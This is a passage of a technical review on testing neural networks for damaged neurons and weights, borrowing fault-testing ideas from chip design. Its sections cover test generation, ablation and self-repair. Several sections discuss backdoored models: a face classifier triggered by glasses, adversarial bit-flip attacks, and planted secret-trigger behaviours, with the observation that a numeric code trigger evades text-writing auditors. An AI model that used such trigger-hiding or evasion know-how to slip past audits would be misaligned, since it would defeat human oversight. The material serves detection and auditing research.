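| Convolutional, final layers, stuck at 3 | 0% | 25% | 100% |
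| Convolutional, final layers, 10% stuck at 6 | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Convolutional, filter stuck at 6 | 66% | 88% | 100% |
| Convolutional, about 6% of filters stuck at 0 | 19% | 19% | 88% |

Adversarial images do poorly because they are altered to fool a single network, not to make two networks disagree. The generated patterns detect the most faults in every row, but their lead is smallest for a filter stuck at 6, which even random images reveal two times in three. A coverage figure for stuck neurons therefore needs to include the value of v. The samples also seem small, since all the MLP percentages are multiples of five. That would fit a single layer of 20 neurons, in which case 95% means 19 faults detected and one missed.

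### Compacting the test set

A pattern generated for one neuron often reveals damage to others, so using one pattern per fault is wasteful. Moussa and colleagues tried two ways to shrink the set. The greedy method lists which faults each pattern detects, keeps the pattern that detects the most, removes those faults from the list, and repeats. In their example of six patterns for six faulty neurons, one pattern detects four of the faults and another detects the remaining two, so the other four patterns are unnecessary.

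The alternative is k-means clustering, a standard algorithm that groups the test images by how similar they look, so that a few can represent the rest. The greedy method preserves coverage automatically, but clustering does not account for which faults the images detect, so the tester has to measure coverage again afterwards.

For the MLP with one neuron stuck at 0, the greedy method made the set 6.3 times smaller and clustering made it 4.7 times smaller. The greedy method did better in four of the six settings in the table above and took about 2 milliseconds, while clustering took up to a second. Applying clustering after the greedy method reduced the sets further, making them 6 to 17 times smaller than the originals. Neither method guarantees the smallest possible set, because finding it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

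### Many damaged weights at once

Computers store weights as strings of bits, so another fault model flips bits. In the common 32-bit format, the size of the error depends on which bit flips and on the stored value. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸ but turns 2 into 0, while flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 changes it by only about 0.00000006. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) uses this dependence on the stored value to estimate the harm from bit flips with fewer simulated faults. For convolutional networks and transformers, it needed on average 44.9 times fewer for activations and 11.2 times fewer for weights. The method doesn't produce tests, but generating tests requires the same kind of simulation.

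In a second paper, Moussa, Hefenbrock and Tahoori, in *Compact Test Pattern Generation For Multiple Faults In Deep Neural Networks*, generate tests for damage to many weights at once. They pick a percentage of the weights at random and flip a percentage of the bits in each. One such random combination counts as one fault. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Make a list F of 50 to 200 random faults.
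2. Search for the input x* = argmax over x of min over f in F of o(x, f), where o is the squared distance between the outputs of the sound and damaged networks.
3. Run x* through the sound network and through every damaged network still on the list. Remove each fault that changes the label.
4. Add x* to the test set, and return to step 2 until the list is empty.

The "min" in step 2 makes the search raise the smallest distance. Suppose one input gives distances of 1.4, 1.4 and 0 for three faults, and another gives 0.7 for all three. The first has the higher average, but the algorithm prefers the second because it has some effect on every fault. A single input is then more likely to remove many faults, so the algorithm does much of the compaction during the search.

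| Network | Patterns | Targeted faults detected | Unseen faults detected | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP (MNIST) | 9–13 | 100% | 98.2–98.7% | 1–3 minutes |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 4–31 | 100% | 97.8–98.7% | 2–140 minutes |
| ConvNet-7 (CIFAR-10) | 2–21 | 100% | 99.5–99.9% | 5–92 minutes |

The loop runs until it has detected every listed fault, so the 100% detection rate is guaranteed. The detection rate on 1,000 other random faults is more informative, and Moussa and colleagues also regard it as the most important figure. With a sample of that size, the margin of error is at most about one percentage point.

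But these faults are severe, affecting 5% or 10% of all the weights and flipping at least half the bits in each affected weight. The paper also shows that flipping half the bits in even 5% of the weights greatly reduces ConvNet-7's accuracy, so ordinary test images might well reveal the damage too. It doesn't compare the patterns with ordinary images to check this. High coverage of such faults also isn't evidence that the patterns would detect a single damaged weight.

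Both papers count a fault only if the label changes. Moussa and colleagues argue that users often see only labels, that probabilities vary a little even on sound hardware, and that a fault that causes no misclassification is safe to ignore. The last reason is weak for an audit. In the small example above, the fault leaves the label unchanged on input (1, 0) but makes it wrong on (3, 1). An auditor who can read the probabilities could count any change in them that clearly exceeds normal variation.

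### Removing untestable faults from the list

The loop above would never end if the list included an untestable fault. Gheshlaghi, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Test Pattern Generation for Printed Neuromorphic Circuits*, try to remove such faults in advance. They test tiny analog networks made by printing resistors and transistors, where the usual faults are broken connections and short circuits. They simulate these faults electrically, group those with nearly the same effect, and discard any that don't change the output on a large set of random inputs. For each remaining fault, the gradient search starts from the best of 100 random inputs, so it is less likely to start where there is no gradient.

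Across nine networks, the generated patterns detected 93% of the remaining faults on average, while random patterns detected 62%. The method used 179 patterns on average and random testing used 90, although according to the abstract the method used fewer.

The 93% depends heavily on which faults were discarded. One network, for a medical dataset on acute inflammation, started with 362 faults. Grouping reduced them to 220, and removing those judged untestable left 123. The patterns detected 115, which is 93.5% of 123 but only 52% of 220. Many of the removals are probably justified, because the fault list included an inverter circuit for every weight, even those that don't need one. The rule for removing faults is also fairly cautious, since a fault stays on the list if it changes the output at all. But random inputs can't prove that a fault is untestable, whereas an exhaustive chip search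 can.

### Spiking networks

Researchers have also developed tests for spiking networks, whose neurons exchange brief pulses over time. These networks run on neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of the brain to save energy. *SpikeFI* (Spyrou, Hamdioui and Stratigopoulos, 2024) catalogues the common fault models. A dead neuron never fires, and a saturated one fires constantly. Milder faults change a neuron's firing threshold or the time it needs to recover between pulses. A weight can drop to zero, jump to an extreme value or have a flipped bit. Most of these faults are harmless, so test designers concentrate on critical faults, which make the network's answer wrong.

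Fault simulation is the slowest part of generating tests, because a search like that of Moussa and colleagues must rerun the damaged network after every adjustment to the input. *Minimum Time Maximum Fault Coverage Testing of Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2024) avoids fault simulation during the search. It directly rewards an input for exciting faults and carrying their effects to the output, the same two conditions that a chip test must satisfy. On three benchmarks, this cut the time to generate a test from days to hours and the time to run it from minutes to seconds, with near-perfect fault coverage. The test lasts about as long as a few ordinary samples, so a device could repeat it while in use.

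This is the most promising way to scale to larger networks, because the computation needed for the search no longer has to grow with the number of listed faults. A tester still needs to run fault simulation at the end to measure coverage, since an input can score well on both rewards and miss particular faults.

### Inputs close to a tie

A tester can also select inputs from an existing dataset. *Compact Functional Testing for Neuromorphic Computing Circuits* ranks samples by the difference in pulse counts between the top two classes, because a small disturbance can change the answer when the two are nearly tied. The paper reports that about ten of these nearly tied samples detect nearly all critical faults, both in simulation and on a real neuromorphic chip.

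*Safety Grading in DNNs. Innovation in Verification* (Murphy, 2024) describes a similar result by researchers at Intel and the University of Texas at Dallas. They simulated an AI chip with a 256 × 256 grid of arithmetic units and inserted faults that made it misclassify 5% of images. Ten random images detected 25% of the faults, while the ten images the network was least confident about detected all of them. Murphy's co-author Raúl Camposano doubts whether this would hold for tasks with far more classes, such as face recognition.

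In the small example with classes A and B, the tie is at h = 2. An input with h = 2.1 would reveal a fault that lowered the neuron's output by only 5%, because h would fall to 1.995 and the label would change to B. Detecting a fault that raised h requires an input just below the tie, so a test set needs inputs on both sides.

He et al. measure sensitivity to damage more directly. They look for inputs that maximise the sum of (∂output/∂weight)² over the outputs and weights, where each derivative is the change in an output per small change in a weight. This requires no list of faults. However, if a ReLU neuron outputs 0 for an input, the next layer multiplies the neuron's outgoing weights by 0, so that input can't reveal damage to them. They therefore select a few inputs that together activate as many neurons as possible. Parameter coverage is the share of weights that a set of inputs exposes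 in this way.

With fewer than ten inputs, the method detected over 99% of the model changes tested, even when only the top label was visible. The tests included a face classifier with a backdoor that made it misidentify anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses. But the inputs were optimised only for weights in the last layer, on the grounds that every known attack changed that layer. The detection rate therefore applies to those attacks, and damage confined to an earlier layer could be harder to detect.

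### Damage chosen by an attacker

Random faults are a reasonable model of hardware defects, but an attacker can choose to flip the bits that do the most harm. In *NNTesting*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues cite an attack that reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. A random sample of flips would almost certainly miss that combination.

They solved this by attacking their own model first. They generated 1,000 damaged versions with a known attack and used gradients to find inputs that the sound and damaged versions classify differently. This often produced around 100,000 candidates, from which they chose between 20 and 399 that together best distinguish the damaged versions from one another. When a deployed copy gives wrong answers, its owner can find the damaged version with the most similar answers and restore the same flipped bits in the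 deployed copy.

The success rate on 3,000 further damaged versions ranged from 69% to 95%, depending on the network. These figures include repair, which is harder than detection, so they aren't comparable with the 97.8–99.9% for random faults. The same attack produced the 1,000 training cases and the 3,000 test cases. An attacker who knew of the test could look for other harmful bits.

### Accelerators and language models

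Almost all the networks above are image classifiers, and many are tiny. The MLP has 60 hidden neurons, while the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million. Running one search for each neuron and each stuck value in that model would require millions of searches, each of which would run its 27 billion weights many times. Recent work on larger models tests the hardware underneath the network or looks for any change, without a list of faults.

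Some chip defects escape manufacturing tests. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes how permanent faults in graphics processors can corrupt a language model's weights during training without causing a crash. The finished model is then already damaged, so comparing it with an identical copy would not reveal the damage.

*FLARE* (Venkatasubramanian, Wan and Cadambe, 2026) locates faulty weight registers in systolic arrays, the grids of arithmetic units that many AI chips use to multiply tables of numbers. Each column of the grid multiplies inputs by stored weights and adds the results. If every input is 1, a wrong total shows that the column has a fault but not which row. FLARE uses inputs that have no common factors, such as 3, 5 and 7 for the first three rows. If the weight in the second row is too high by 4, the total is too high by 4 × 5 = 20. Of the three inputs, only 5 divides 20, so the fault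 is in the second row.

Some errors could come from more than one row. If the weight is too high by 3, the total is off by 15, which is divisible by both 3 and 5. In a second pass with every input set to 1, the total is off by 3, so the row is 15 ÷ 3 = 5. For arrays of up to 256 × 256 units and 16-bit numbers, one pass finds the right row with a probability above 98% and takes less than 1% of the time needed for one block of the network's normal multiplication. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues checked this in a simulator loaded with weights from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model.

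The test works so well because the tester reads the column totals directly, before an activation function or a later layer can hide an error. The test assumes at most one faulty register per column and doesn't cover faults in the adders or input registers. Since it treats the weights as plain numbers, it can confirm that a chip stores them correctly but can't detect whether someone supplied the wrong ones.

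In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) use the same idea of near ties to detect changes in language models that they can reach only over the internet. At a temperature of zero (the setting with the least randomness), a model normally gives the same first token every time. If two tokens are tied as the most likely, the output varies between them, and even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but they are common in practice because computers round numbers and calculations vary slightly between runs.

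To find such prompts, they send random short inputs three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each prompt as a reference, then later sample a few more to compare with it. In a controlled test, they altered nine open models, with 0.5 billion to 9 billion weights, by further training, deleting weights or adding noise. They scored the method by the probability that it gives a changed model a higher suspicion score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.9 overall, compared with 0.61 for the best rival that uses only output text and costs the same to run. After a single step of further training, which changes the weights very little, it still scored 0.87.

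They then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these changes matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion.

The method compares a service's answers with its earlier ones, so it needs no separate good copy of the model, but it can't tell whether the model was sound to begin with. A changed answer doesn't identify the altered part. The method also has no equivalent of fault coverage, so when the answers stay the same, the auditor doesn't know what share of the neurons or weights the prompts would have revealed as damaged.

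## Finding inputs that drive a chosen neuron

A test for a damaged neuron has to give the neuron a wrong value and carry the error to the output. Sometimes an auditor needs only an input that sets the neuron to a chosen value, which is the controllability half of a chip test. Even without an undamaged copy of the network, the auditor can use such an input to check a claim about what the neuron does. If a neuron is described as responding to legal citations, but the input that activates it most is a recipe, the description is wrong or incomplete.

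### Gradient ascent on images

The oldest method is activation maximisation. It starts from any image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels along the gradient that raises the neuron's activation. When a ReLU neuron is off, that gradient is zero, so the search can instead use the gradient of the neuron's weighted sum before the ReLU, which is usually nonzero.

The resulting images often look nothing like photographs, and a neuron in the first layer shows why. If x₁ and x₂ in the earlier example, h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1), are pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, the weighted sum always rises with x₁ and falls with x₂, so the search ends at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. With a thousand pixels, it would turn every pixel with a positive weight white and every pixel with a negative weight black, whatever the starting image. Deeper neurons are more complicated, but nothing keeps the search near real images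 unless the tester adds a constraint.

### Gradient search on text

Text is harder because it can't change gradually. A search can smoothly adjust the numbers that a language model uses for each token, but the result usually falls between real tokens. Rounding it to the nearest token can lose most of the activation. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore use the gradient only to shortlist tokens, and then run the model to see which ones work:

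1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens each.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient to estimate which 512 tokens would most improve the score at each position.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt by swapping one token for a shortlisted one.
4. Run the model on every variant, keep the best, and return to step 2, for 300 rounds in all.

A search for activation alone produces gibberish, so the score includes a penalty for unnatural text:

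score = activation − λ × average surprise

Thompson and colleagues, who use eight values of λ at once, keep the best prompt for each. The prompts range from natural text that activates the neuron weakly to garbled text that activates it strongly. The surprise of a token is −ln p, where p is the probability that a language model gave it. Ordinary 12-token passages have an average surprise of 3.7, and Thompson and colleagues count an average below 6 as reasonably normal.

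In one closely studied neuron of the model Pythia-12B, activations above 5 came almost only from phrases that introduce examples. The search found the misspelling "exmaple", the Spanish "ejemplo" and doubled phrases such as "ie for example", some of which a tester would be very unlikely to find in a corpus. Below 5, many other kinds of text activated the neuron, so its strongest inputs show only what activates it at the top of its range.

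The search is also unreliable. In 60 runs on this neuron from different random starts, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. An auditor who stopped after a bad run would have missed the neuron's main role and might have concluded that it was hard to activate.

For a few neurons, this search takes less compute than scanning a large corpus. One run tries about 8 × 32 × 300 = 76,800 prompts, or 0.9 million tokens. But a single corpus scan serves every neuron, so beyond about 11,000 neurons the searches would process more text than one scan of 10 billion tokens. An audit of every neuron in a large model would cover far more neurons than that.

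### Solving for the input

A suitable input may exist even if a gradient search fails to find one. For ReLU networks, a tester can instead treat the input as an unknown and solve for it.

A ReLU neuron is on when its weighted sum is positive and off when it is negative. Once the tester fixes the state of every neuron in the earlier layers, each activation up to the target neuron is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The tester can then find the input by solving a linear program, which means minimising one such sum while keeping others within limits. Computers solve even large linear programs quickly.

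Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, use this to extend a set of test images. Concolic testing, a method from software engineering, alternates between concrete runs of a program and symbolic reasoning about it. Their program runs the existing tests and picks a neuron that has never been on, along with the image that came closest to activating it. It then copies the on/off pattern that this image produced in the earlier layers and writes these constraints:

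| Neuron | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Earlier neuron that was on | u ≥ 0 and v = u |
| Earlier neuron that was off | u < 0 and v = 0 |
| Target neuron, which was off | u ≥ 0 |

The linear program finds the image closest to the original among those that satisfy the constraints, where distance is the largest change to any pixel.

A two-neuron network illustrates the method. Let the pixels x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, the first neuron be h = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the target be n = max(0, h − 0.5). The starting image (0.6, 0.4) gives h = 0.2, so n is off. If h stays on, it equals x₁ − x₂, so turning n on requires x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 to be positive. Suppose the tester requires it to be at least 0.1, which means x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.6. The nearest solution raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by 0.2 each, giving (0.8, 0.2) and n = 0.1.

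The starting image can determine whether the program has a solution. At (0.4, 0.6), the first neuron is off. If the program keeps it off, then h = 0 and the target's sum is −0.5, so no solution exists. The target can still activate, but only under a different pattern.

Starting from one image, Sun and colleagues' program activated 97.6% of the neurons in a classifier of handwritten digits and 85.0% in a classifier of small colour photographs. DeepXplore, an earlier tool that uses gradients, activated 81–83% and 78–83% respectively. DeepXplore finished in seconds, while Sun and colleagues allowed their program up to 12 hours. Their program abandons a neuron once the search has gone on too long, so the neurons it missed may be impossible to activate or just difficult.

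### Proving that no input works

To prove that a neuron can't activate, a solver has to rule out every on/off pattern. This is sometimes easy. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) introduces its notation with a small network whose inputs lie between 0 and 1. One of the network's neurons happens to compute max(0, −2x₂), which is 0 for every permitted input.

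In other cases, the neurons have to be considered together. Suppose that

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

n = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1.5)

with both inputs again between 0 and 1. Each of h₁ and h₂ can reach 1, so a check that bounds them separately allows n's sum to be as high as 0.5 and settles nothing. But they can't both be positive. If only h₁ is on, n's sum is x₁ − x₂ − 1.5, which is at most −0.5. The same holds if only h₂ is on. If the inputs are equal, the sum is −1.5. No permitted input activates n.

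A stuck-at-0 fault on n is therefore untestable, and an auditor can remove it from the list with a proof. A proof is much stronger than the rule used for the printed circuits in the previous section, which discarded faults after trying random inputs. But this proof covers only that fault. If n were stuck at 3, a test might well detect it, because the stuck value would differ from the correct one on every input. The proof also depends on which inputs are permitted. If x₁ could be 2, the input (2, 0) would activate n.

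The search is difficult because there are so many possible patterns. In the small digit classifier from the previous section, a neuron in the third hidden layer has 40 neurons before it, which have 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) conceivable patterns. Solvers rule out many patterns at once by computing bounds, but no known shortcut works for every network. Sun and colleagues note that deciding whether any test can meet this kind of requirement is NP-complete.

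ReLU neurons can in fact reproduce the satisfiability problem directly. If every pixel is either 0 or 1, then

a AND b = max(0, a + b − 1)

a OR b = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b)

NOT a = 1 − a

Someone can use these pieces to build a network in which one neuron activates exactly when a given logical formula is true. Finding an input that activates a chosen neuron is therefore as hard, in the worst case, as finding a test for a chip.

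In 2018, exact constraint solvers were limited to networks with hundreds of neurons, according to Sun and colleagues. Huang and colleagues likewise found that methods with guarantees worked only on small networks or gave approximate bounds. Solvers have since improved, especially for analyzing small changes to a single image. A proof that a neuron never activates must cover every permitted input, and the bounds are much looser over such a large range.

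Language models pose a further problem because their gated neurons and attention blocks multiply signals together, so fixing which neurons are on doesn't reduce the network to a set of weighted sums. Gated neurons also rarely output exactly 0, so an auditor would have to choose a threshold and ask whether the activation can pass it. The answer would depend on the threshold chosen.

### Language models that write the input

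People can also activate a neuron by guessing what it responds to and writing an example. Language models now do this at scale, starting from passages that already activate the neuron, with the important words marked. In one example from a procedure by EleutherAI, a research group, the marked phrases were "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The model lists the words that stand out, looks for what they share, considers which next tokens the neuron makes more likely, and writes a description. A good description here would be "English idioms", which another model could test by writing new idioms.

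A single description of a neuron with several roles may be too vague to be useful. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats the passages that most strongly activate such a neuron as a mixture of groups, one per concept, and aims to describe each group separately.

Tigges and colleagues used their agents' descriptions to write text that activates neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A corpus that large contains many chances for a strong activation, so this result is good evidence that the descriptions capture what drives the neurons hardest. An auditor also needs to know how often the method fails.

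In another test, run over whole passages, a model used the descriptions to predict a neuron's activation on each token, and the predictions replaced the real activations where the neuron fires strongly. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron, so the descriptions leave out a good deal even for strong activations, where they work best.

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, measured failures for a related method. They trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to receive a direction in the residual stream and write text that produces it in the original model. The reward for a text is

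max over tokens t of cos(v, h_t)

where v is the chosen direction, h_t is the residual stream at token t, and the cosine is 1 when the two point the same way. The score comes from running the original model on the text, so no human or AI judge has to decide whether the text fits.

They tried 512 learned features, not neurons. With eight attempts per feature, the results were:

| Result | Share of features |
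|---|---|
| Activated at all | 89% |
| Reached half the highest activation in a 10-million-token corpus | 78% |
| Exceeded the highest activation in that corpus | about 30% |

Another 56 attempts per feature reduced the share that never activated from about 11% to 6.5%. The failures were concentrated in rare features and in those that depend on layout. The method missed 29% of features for lists and tables, but 0.1% of features for topics. Another language model wrote text that activates these features after being given examples from the corpus, so such text exists. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that a direction alone may not contain enough information about the context in which its feature appears. If they are right, an agent that can read examples and run experiments has an advantage over a model that is given only the direction.

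The search by Thompson and colleagues took 280 times as much computing time per target as generating 64 texts with the trained writer, so the writer is a more realistic way to test a very large number of parts. But the writer's success rate could be different for gated neurons, because a gated neuron reads two directions and multiplies the results.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues made small changes to the model so that it would produce certain words after a secret trigger. Each change reads one direction and writes another, much as a neuron does. When the trigger was a topic such as Norway or violins, 69% of the texts written for the reading direction named it, but none did when the trigger was a three-digit code. Searching a corpus did worse on topics, at 49%, and slightly better on codes, at 5%. This test is more worrying for an auditor, because someone who wanted to hide a behaviour would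 have good reason to choose a code.

Descriptions can also have less obvious gaps. The neuron that adds "John" for both the password-cracking program and the Gospel writer had an automated description of when it activates, but Shone and Dunlap point out that this description doesn't mention John. Text written from it could activate the neuron strongly without testing the role that matters in those two cases.

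### Inputs outside normal use

Many of these inputs would never occur in ordinary use, and whether they count as evidence depends on what the auditor wants to know.

Chip testers routinely use artificial states. For example, a counter that runs from 0 to 9 may store its value in four bits, which can also hold 10 to 15. The counter never reaches those values in normal operation, but a tester can use a scan chain to load 12 and check what the circuit does next. This test is valid because the design determines the correct response even to 12, so a different response reveals a physical flaw. However, the flaw may never matter in use, so the maker may throw away a chip that would have worked.

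Likewise, an auditor who has a good copy of a network can use a strange image or a garbled prompt as a legitimate test, because the good copy provides the expected answer.

Without a good copy, an artificial input shows only that the neuron can reach a certain activation, not that it does so in use or that anything is wrong. Sun and colleagues partly address this by accepting a generated image only if it is close to one whose correct label they know, so that the label should still apply. The digit classifier labeled about 14% of the images generated to activate neurons differently from their nearest originals, and these are real errors on nearly normal images. The rule works less well for text, where changing one word can reverse the meaning.

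The range of normal inputs also depends on who supplies them. A classifier fed by a fixed factory camera may never see anything like an image from gradient ascent. A public chatbot receives misspellings, code and deliberate attacks, so "exmaple" is an ordinary input. Attackers who have the weights can run the same searches as auditors. testingthewaters also argues for looking beyond ordinary text, because interpretability research is supposed to find problematic behaviour before users do.

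An auditor should therefore decide which inputs are permitted before searching, since a proof that a neuron can't activate needs the same decision. For text, an auditor can use a range of λ values, as Thompson and colleagues did, to report how strongly each neuron responds at different levels of naturalness. Even then, one search isn't enough, because the best activation of their "example" neuron varied from 0 to 8.6 between runs with average surprise held below 5.

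## Switching parts off one at a time, and why single faults stay hidden

An auditor with a set of inputs needs to know which damaged parts those inputs would reveal. Ablation can serve as fault simulation for a neural network. The auditor switches off one part at a time, reruns the inputs and records which outputs change in a table with a row for each part and a column for each input.

When an ablation changes the output, a chip tester counts the fault as detected, while an interpretability researcher concludes that the part matters on that input. An ablation that leaves the output unchanged is harder to interpret. The part may be useless, but it may also be that no input activated it or that other parts compensated for its loss.

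The tester also has to decide how large a change counts. Spyrou and colleagues separate faults whose effects never reach the output from faults that change the output but leave the final answer correct. For language models, a common measure that registers both kinds of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ p(t) · ln(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the intact model's probability for the next token t, q(t) is the damaged model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. If the two models agree exactly, D is 0. If the damage lowers "are" from 0.9 to 0.5 and raises "is" from 0.1 to 0.5, D is about 0.37. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) treat a prediction as preserved if D is at most 0.2 and as disrupted if D is at least 0.7 in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*.

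### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Zero and mean ablation both hold a neuron at a fixed value, as a stuck-at fault does. Resampled ablation has no stuck-at equivalent because it copies the neuron's activation from another input, so the value changes from run to run.

The choice can decide whether a neuron looks important. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, and later layers use the difference to judge whether a statement is true. Suppose also that 70% of the statements in the dataset are true, so the average activation is 2.4. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale:

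λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

where a is the activation on the original statement, a′ is the activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, m is their midpoint and v is the replacement. For a true statement in the example, this simplifies to λ = v − 2.

| Replacement | Activation | Dose λ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | +1 |
| Dataset mean | 2.4 | +0.4 |
| Midpoint of the pair | 2 | 0 |
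| Resampled from a false statement | 1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

Mean ablation removes less than a third of the difference between true and false statements, so the neuron may look unimportant. Zero ablation gives a stronger signal of falsehood than any false statement does, so it may make the neuron look critical. The effect of resampling ranges from none to a full reversal, depending on which statement is drawn.

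Zero ablation is the right choice for an auditor worried about a dead neuron in hardware, because it reproduces the fault. It is less suitable for learning what a neuron contributes in normal use because, as Arora and colleagues note, it may produce activations unlike the model's normal ones. Auditors therefore need to state the replacement value when they report a coverage figure based on ablation, just as they do for stuck neurons.

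### The cost for one model

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Ablating each neuron once on each of 1,000 inputs takes about 459 million forward passes (runs of the model from input to output). A forward pass needs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. With inputs of 100 tokens, this would take about three weeks on one graphics processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which a laboratory could easily afford.

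Pairs of neurons are another matter. There are

458,752 × 458,751 / 2 ≈ 105 billion

of them, and the same processor would need about 13,000 years. For groups of three, the number of combinations rises to about 16 quadrillion.

Chip engineers have several ways to shorten fault simulation, and some also work for neural networks. For example, they merge faults that have the same effect. In a gated neuron, setting every weight in w_up to zero makes the activation zero, and setting every weight in w_down to zero removes the same contribution from the residual stream, so an auditor can count both as one fault, a dead neuron. But two different neurons almost never have exactly the same effect, so merging doesn't shorten the list of 458,752 neurons.

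Engineers also drop a fault from the simulation as soon as one test detects it. If 5% of inputs reveal a particular dead neuron, the simulator runs about 20 inputs on average before detecting it, instead of all 1,000. This saves the least time when most faults are hard to detect, because the simulator has to run every input for a fault it never detects. Dropping a fault early also leaves the number of inputs it affects unknown, and an auditor may want that number to judge how serious the fault is.

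A simulator can also reuse the fault-free network's results for the layers before the fault, since the fault doesn't affect them. SpikeFI, the fault simulator for spiking networks by Spyrou and colleagues, includes this speed-up as "late start". If faults are spread evenly over the layers, starting at the faulty layer saves about half the computation.

Gradients save far more. Shilov and colleagues score each neuron by

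score = |h · ∂ ln p(ŷ) / ∂h|

where h is the neuron's activation and p(ŷ) is the probability of the model's preferred next token. The derivative measures how quickly ln p(ŷ) changes with h, so multiplying by h estimates the effect of setting the activation to zero. One forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the derivatives, give this score for every neuron at once. For 1,000 inputs, that means 1,000 passes in each direction instead of 459 million forward passes.

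The estimate works reasonably well for shortlisting neurons. Earlier research had identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that do addition. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 61% to 93% of them, depending on the kind of question. Arora and colleagues got better results with a variant that replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when computing derivatives. The variant needs one backward pass, while the method they compared it with used ten. But both methods rely on local slopes, so they can miss a neuron whose removal matters only after something else has changed.

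### Estimating the rate from a sample

An auditor who only wants to know what share of neuron faults the tests detect can simulate a random sample. If the true share is p, the share in a random sample of n neurons has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. To keep the error below e, the auditor needs

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / e²

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. For an error of one percentage point, e = 0.01, so

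n = 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0001 = 9,604

This sample needs about 9.6 million forward passes on 1,000 inputs, which would take the processor in the example about 11 hours. The sample size hardly depends on the size of the network, so the method also works for much larger models.

But random sampling, though good for estimating coverage, is a poor way to find a rare fault. The sample would include any particular neuron with a probability of only 9,604 / 458,752, or about 2%. If ten neurons in the model were critical, the sample would miss all ten about 81% of the time. Even if none of the 9,604 sampled neurons were critical, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence only that the model has no more than about 140 critical neurons.

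### How one part hides the loss of another

Suppose two neurons a and b support the same answer, and a later layer computes y = min(1, a + b). On some input, both activations are 1, so y is 1. Ablating either neuron alone leaves y at 1, but ablating both drops it to 0. Each neuron therefore seems to have no effect when tested alone, although the answer depends on having at least one of them. The gradients of y with respect to a and b are also zero, because a small reduction in either activation leaves y at 1.

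A chip tester would deal with this by choosing a different input. For an OR gate, the pattern a = 1, b = 0 reveals whether a is stuck at 0. In a network, the tester can't set the two neurons directly, since both respond to the same text. If they nearly always activate together, there may be no input that activates only one, and then a fault in just one of them can't be detected, like a fault in a redundant circuit.

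### Self-repair

Researchers documented this kind of compensation in 2022 in GPT-2-small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model normally scores "Mary" 2.57 points above "John", and that switching off all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, or 11%, because eight backup heads compensate. Switching off the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

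In 2023 McGrath and colleagues named this self-repair the Hydra effect. A year later, Rushing and Nanda concluded that it was noisy and probably had no single mechanism. In two studies from 2026, researchers try to make it more predictable.

Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of parts S:

growth = (effect of removing the candidate after S) − (effect of removing it with S in place)

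A backup should score high because it matters only once S is gone. An irrelevant head scores 0, as does a head that matters equally with and without S. Gong and colleagues prove that this second measurement is sometimes necessary by constructing a case in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant part have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, so no score based on those measurements can distinguish them.

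One experiment on GPT-2-small removed the three name mover heads and ranked the other 141 heads. A randomly chosen backup head scored higher than a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that measured only the intact model and 50% for chance. When other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed instead, the backups scored higher only about 40% of the time, so the ranking reflects what these particular backups replace, not just how much damage the removal does.

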